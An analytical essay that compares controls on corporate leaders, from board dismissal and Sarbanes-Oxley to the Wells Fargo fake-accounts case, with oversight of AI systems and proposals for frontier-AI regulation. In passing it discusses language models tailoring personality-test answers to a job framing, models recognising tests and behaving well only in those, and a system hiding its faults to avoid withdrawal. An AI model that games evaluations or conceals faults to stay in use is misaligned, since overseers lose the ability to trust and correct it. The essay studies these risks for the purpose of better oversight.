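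Questionnaires for language models have the same weakness as questionnaires for people. Popa and colleagues gave seven models about 1,000 multiple-choice items for each dark triad trait. Each item described a situation and offered two answers typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The models answered the same items several times. Only the introduction changed, and no introduction told them how to answer. One promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Another presented the items as an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and a third as an assessment for a senior post restructuring an organization, which would involve decisions that hurt employees.

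For the job at the treatment centre, all seven models lowered their psychopathy scores, and most also lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores. For the restructuring job, most raised those two scores. When the researchers explicitly told the models to look ruthless, both scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

The last result mainly confirms that models follow instructions. The earlier ones are more worrying, because the models adapted to the job without being told to. But this doesn't show that they wanted the job, since a model might treat the job description as a hint about what sort of person to imitate. Most of the models also dated from 2025 or earlier. Popa and colleagues measured answers to questionnaires, and Berg and Lulla found that such answers can change while a model's other choices stay the same.

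The experiment does show that developers have an advantage over recruiters, who never learn what an applicant would have answered with nothing at stake. Popa and colleagues could compare a model's answers item by item and measure how far each introduction had moved them. A developer could use the same method to find out which tests its model adapts to, and trust those less. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that is told its answers are private may not treat them as private.

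Repeating tests is also very useful if the model does not recognize them. Suppose a model misuses a password once in every 1,000 opportunities. A developer who runs 5,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing this at least once. But if the model recognizes 99% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, the chance falls to about 5%, and the developer would need about 500,000 tests to get back to 99%.

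A developer can also examine the model's internal activity, as Berg and Lulla did. This may be AI's closest equivalent to the brain scans that Althaus and Baumann imagine, though the comparison is an inference. Both methods face a similar difficulty, because a detector of bad motives needs known examples to learn from. Researchers can create examples by training models to have dark traits, as Lulla and colleagues did. But the internal activity of a model trained on questionnaire answers may be quite different from that of a model that learned to seek power while finishing tasks.

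## Limiting leaders once they are appointed

No selection method catches every bad candidate, so organizations also limit what leaders can do once they have the job. According to *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (Kay and Vojtech, 2015), American public companies control their chief executives mainly through incentive pay, debt, the structure of share ownership, and independent directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the company.

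Some controls work by deterrence. A chief executive may follow a rule because she expects to lose her job or her bonus if she breaks it. Other controls block the action itself. If a large payment needs a second signature, she cannot make it alone, whatever she wants. Deterrence is less certain to work on an AI system because it depends on what a leader cares about.

### Dismissal by the board

The threat of dismissal may restrain a chief executive, and if it doesn't, the board can dismiss her. Highly overconfident chief executives are more likely to be dismissed, as Goel and Thakor's model predicts.

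But a board that judges by results alone will be slow to act. Suppose that luck gives a company's yearly results a standard deviation of 1, and that an unsuitable chief executive lowers the average result by 0.5. The board looks at her average over n years and sets the bar so that it would wrongly dismiss only 5% of sound chief executives. Its chance of catching an unsuitable one is

chance = Φ(0.5√n − 1.645)

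where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The chance is about 13% after one year and 26% after four, and it takes eleven years to reach one half. A board that knows how the results came about can act much sooner, since one set of falsified accounts is reason enough.

The threat of dismissal can also backfire. A chief executive who already expects to lose her job has little more to lose if a gamble fails, so she may take the kind of risk the board wanted to prevent.

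### Sarbanes-Oxley and overconfident chief executives

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It required chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts. At about the same time, the main stock exchanges changed their rules to require more independent directors. Goel and Thakor predicted that the act would make boards less keen on overconfident managers and reduce investment.

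*Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) examined whether more independent boards improved the decisions of overconfident chief executives. It treated the act and the new exchange rules as a natural experiment, an outside change that researchers can use almost as if they had arranged it. An earlier version, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), reported that after the act these executives invested less, took less risk, paid out more in dividends and made better acquisitions, and that their companies' operating performance and market value improved.

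So investment did fall among the people Goel and Thakor had in mind. This study doesn't test their other prediction, about whom boards would choose, because it followed the behavior of chief executives already in office.

The result is less clear than it first looks. The stock market also crashed around 2002, which might have sobered overconfident people more than others regardless of what Congress did. Companies whose boards already met the new rules provide a check on this, because they went through the same crash but the rules changed little for them. Executives can also make their operating results look better by putting off spending on research or maintenance. Kay and Vojtech found that companies adjusted their other controls when the rules changed, apparently to find a better mix, so independent directors may not be the only cause.

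The drawback is that overconfident chief executives invested less after 2002, and given their record on patents, some of the projects they gave up may have been good ones. The rise in market value suggests that shareholders were better off overall, but share prices don't include what an abandoned invention would have been worth to everyone else.

Lawsuits also seem to restrain overconfident executives. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that companies with overconfident executives were more likely to face shareholder class actions, though better governance, such as that after Sarbanes-Oxley, reduced the risk. Overconfident chief executives appeared to moderate their behaviour after a lawsuit, but by then the harm had been done.

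### Risk officers and limits on power

Banks also employ risk officers, whose job is to stop colleagues from taking dangerous risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk controls at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies, based on how each organized this work. Banks that scored high in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later collapsed. The published version of the paper reports that banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger controls were less exposed to extreme losses and earned more on their assets, so the restraint does not seem to have reduced their profits.

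Cautious banks might both hire strong risk officers and avoid risky securities, in which case the officers would not be the reason for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by accounting for lasting differences between banks, which in effect compares each bank with itself in other years, and for the possibility that a bank's past risk affects its present controls. This makes it more likely that strong risk officers reduce risk, though a new and more cautious chief executive could still strengthen the controls and reduce the risk at the same time.

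American law later required large banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* notes that such a law might achieve nothing, for example if banks comply but treat the requirement as a nuisance. A bank that wants a risk officer will presumably listen to her more than a bank that hired one because it had to.

Another way to limit the harm a bad leader does is to give her less power. Iris Kranefeld's study of mean leaders, which PsyPost reported, covered 281 people in Germany, most of them in lower or middle management. Meanness was associated with worse team performance only among leaders who had a lot of power, such as control over raises and promotions.

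Leaders low in psychopathic traits, though, tended to do better when they had more power. If a company reduced everyone's power to contain its bad managers, it would therefore get less from its good ones. Kranefeld suggests screening for psychopathic traits or monitoring how much power leaders have. However, her evidence can't establish cause and effect, and the leaders chose their own raters.

### What went wrong at Wells Fargo

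Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had nearly every control described so far, yet staff in its retail division, the Community Bank, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The most complete description of what happened is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The bank's independent directors commissioned it from a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

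The division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and her planning chief set sales targets that rose every year. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked regions and districts against one another. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

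Each year's target started from the previous year's sales, including worthless accounts. For example, a hypothetical branch sells 100 accounts that customers want and 20 that they don't. If its target rises by 5% and demand stays the same, it must sell 126 accounts the next year, so the unwanted ones rise from 20 to 26, or by 30%. After another 5% increase, they reach 32.

Employees opened accounts without permission, forged signatures and invented contact details. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. Some employees entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might complain. The bank judged quality by the share of new accounts that customers had put money into, and at one time a sale counted only once the new account had $100 in it. So employees moved money from customers' existing accounts into the new ones. Consultants later identified about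 1.5 million deposit accounts that employees might have opened and funded this way without permission.

When investigators asked employees the reason for the misconduct, they mostly blamed pressure to sell and rarely their bonuses. That answer may be self-serving, but the directors thought it fitted the other evidence. Many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets. The threat of dismissal is supposed to restrain a chief executive, but here it pushed junior employees into misconduct.

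The bank also promoted people largely on sales. The head of the Arizona region took it from last place to first in two years, with rallies and several calls a day about sales. Tolstedt held her up as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods. Arizona was among the worst regions for suspect accounts. The investigation did not measure anyone's personality, so it is not evidence for the claims about dark traits, but it clearly shows a company selecting for results and spreading the methods that produced them.

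### Why the controls did not act

Warnings had begun by 2004, when an internal investigator reported that cases of employees manipulating sales were projected to reach 680 that year, up from 63 in 2000. The same year, Tolstedt herself wrote to the future chief executive, John Stumpf, that a bank that rewarded its staff on sales per day alone would be "asking for trouble". Between 2005 and 2012, the share of new accounts with money in them fell from about 90% to below 80%.

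The directors found that each control had a reason for doing little:

- The division's risk officer answered mainly to Tolstedt, whose division she was supposed to check. The bank's chief risk officer depended on her for information and could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt.
- Human resources had a great deal of information about misconduct but no means of putting it together. The lawyers dealt with one case at a time.
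- The auditors checked whether procedures worked and mostly found that they did. They did not think it was their job to ask why employees kept cheating.
- Until 2015, many people in these departments believed that customers had lost no money, and they did not count opening an account in someone's name as harm in itself.

A habit of deference lay behind all of this. Managers across the bank repeated the phrase "run it like you own it", and Tolstedt's financial record made colleagues still more reluctant to interfere. The better a leader's results, the less closely people examine how she gets them, so they can miss problems with the results themselves.

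Regional leaders on the West Coast did object, arguing for years that the targets were too high and led to bad sales. Senior managers thought they were bargaining over the targets or making excuses for poor management.

Stumpf and his colleagues were even reassured when they learned that the bank was firing about 1% of the division's staff each year for such misconduct, because it seemed to mean that 99% were honest. But many more may have cheated without being caught. If a bank with 100,000 employees fires 1,000 a year for cheating and replaces 30% of its staff every year, then over five years about 250,000 people work there and 5,000 are fired for cheating. If the bank catches only one cheat in five, then 25,000 people cheated, a tenth of everyone who worked there.

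The board was in a weak position to dismiss anyone, because much of what it knew came from the people it was supposed to judge. In May 2015, managers told its risk committee that 230 employees had lost their jobs, although the committee had asked for the total. The true figure for 2014 alone was 1,327. By October 2015, directors had serious doubts about Tolstedt, but they left the decision to Stumpf, who admired her, and she stayed until July 2016. The directors learned only that September, when the bank settled with regulators, that it had fired about 5,300 people over five years.

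This account is the directors' own. On her lawyers' advice, Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and four of the directors oversaw the investigation. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the report largely ignored the board's central role. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls such reports independent in name only, and notes that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors.

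The critics have a point. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed its own conduct in the case. Its *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* found that the board had received regular reports since 2005 in which sales violations were the most common subject of internal complaints. The directors say nobody identified sales practices to them as a significant risk until 2014. That may be true, but they could have drawn that conclusion from the reports.

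The regulator did no better. It had received the same reports since at least early 2010, and CNNMoney's *Feds knew of 700 Wells Fargo whistleblower cases in 2010* reports that it knew of 700 whistleblower complaints that January. It ordered the bank to set up a proper system for handling complaints. Then, according to American Banker's *OCC repeatedly missed chances to spot, fix Wells Fargo sham accounts*, it extended the deadline twice and closed the matter in 2013, although the bank had not fully complied.

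Newspaper articles in 2013 and a lawsuit by the Los Angeles city attorney in 2015 exposed the problem and finally led the bank to abolish its sales targets in September 2016. Reported misconduct had already been falling since the end of 2013, as the bank paid more attention to it and raised its targets more slowly.

### Taking back pay

After the settlement, Wells Fargo's board took money from the executives it held responsible. Stumpf gave up about $41 million in share awards he had not yet received, and the board reclaimed about $28 million that the bank had already paid him. Tolstedt lost awards worth $19 million and share options worth about $47 million. Wells Fargo (2017) put the total for all its executives at more than $180 million.

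Stumpf and Tolstedt had already been paid only about a fifth of the money they lost. Cancelling a future payment is easier than recovering a past one, so a company that wants to be able to take pay away from its executives should defer it. It is less clear that the prospect of losing the money restrains anyone. Stumpf and Tolstedt had far more at stake than their branch staff did, but they didn't change the sales model. They may not have expected the board to act, since it did so only after the scandal was public.

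### The human features behind each measure

These measures work partly because leaders are people. The research on companies does not cover AI systems, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Human feature | Measures that rely on it | Does an AI system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of dismissal | Boards that can remove a chief executive | Not necessarily. A system that wants to stay in use would have a reason to behave, but also a reason to hide its faults. |
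| Money | Bonuses, pay recovery | No. It has no savings or salary that anyone could take back. |
| Legal liability | Sarbanes-Oxley, shareholder lawsuits | No. Courts can hold its developer liable instead. |
| Reputation | Press exposure, references | Hardly. Customers may come to distrust a model, but its developer bears the loss. |
| Limited speed | Audits, monthly or quarterly board meetings | No. It can act within seconds, in thousands of copies. |
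| Colleagues who can refuse | Risk officers, internal complaints | Only where its work needs other people. Its copies are likely to share its faults. |

The threat of dismissal may have no effect on an AI system, but a developer can still withdraw the model. The limits on power in Kranefeld's study also carry over, because they don't depend on how the system responds to threats. For example, preventing a system from approving payments also prevents it from misusing them. But the board at Wells Fargo also had the power to remove people, and was slow to use it on someone with excellent results. A developer would be similarly tempted to delay withdrawing a model that earned most of its revenue.

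Speed makes a large difference to oversight. A manager who makes 20 important decisions a day will make about 100 between weekly reviews, while a thousand copies of an AI agent that each act once a minute will act about ten million times. The misconduct at Wells Fargo built up over more than ten years, and the bank's controls still did not catch up.

Colleagues also limit a leader who needs their help. Tolstedt could not open a million accounts by herself. She needed thousands of employees, and although most went along, enough of them complained, confessed or resigned to leave a record. AI agents given the same targets might open the accounts without complaining. Anderson and colleagues found that unpleasant people tend to lose ground because others stop cooperating with them, but this effect would also weaken for a leader who no longer needed others.

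### Proposals for AI developers in late 2026

The people who run AI companies do have all six features, which is why proposals to limit AI systems mostly aim at the developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out one such plan in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices that developers and societies make. He wants legislation for companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, with five elements:

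- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
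- A company would wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Several of these elements would substitute for human features that AI systems lack. The waiting period gives people some of the time they would have had with a slower-moving human manager. Evaluators inside the company partly fill the role of colleagues who object. The power to block training resembles a board's power of dismissal, except that the government can use it before the model starts work. The investor Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks that this power, combined with the fifth element, would come close to a licence to train.

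Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. In September, it gave outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two further steps. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will try waiting 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

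OpenAI's essay, published the same day as Amodei's, calls for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But Parekh points out that it proposes no waiting period and no role for government in enforcing the limits.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) responded to an earlier version of the plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He argued that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that they are backed by the threat of heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earned a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, they would soon apply for jobs at the company, and that if the AI industry's own funders paid them a matching salary, they would hardly be independent. He thinks the result would look more like Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen,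 than like bank supervision.

The legislation that Amodei proposed in November answers the first objection, because it would make evaluators compulsory and give the government power to act. It would not change the pay gap. Wells Fargo illustrates another difficulty, which Karpf does not mention. The bank's supervisors had legal powers and hundreds of complaints, and still did not find the cause. An evaluator would not be much use if the agency it reported to kept extending deadlines. The banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied suggest that inside critics can help, but those banks had mostly chosen to give their critics authority.

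In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) supports risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the power to block training. Amodei wants a well-defined process so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing these risks is so undeveloped, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

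Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also estimated how long the waiting periods would delay AI progress. In their model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in training, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think the model slightly underestimates this. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

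A delay also helps only if people use it well. Wells Fargo's directors had more than two years between the first newspaper articles and Tolstedt's departure. Two months would be plenty for an evaluator who already knew what to look for and could stop the next step, but far too little for a committee that first had to ask for the figures.

Amodei says that AI developers should remain legally liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He does not think liability is enough to ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives differ from everyone else's. A court can take no more from a company than the company owns, and the harm from a very capable system might exceed that amount.

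None of this is law yet, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Some critics consider the plan too weak. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build powerful AI safely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects learning to build it safely to take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so he doubts that American rules could be enough alone.
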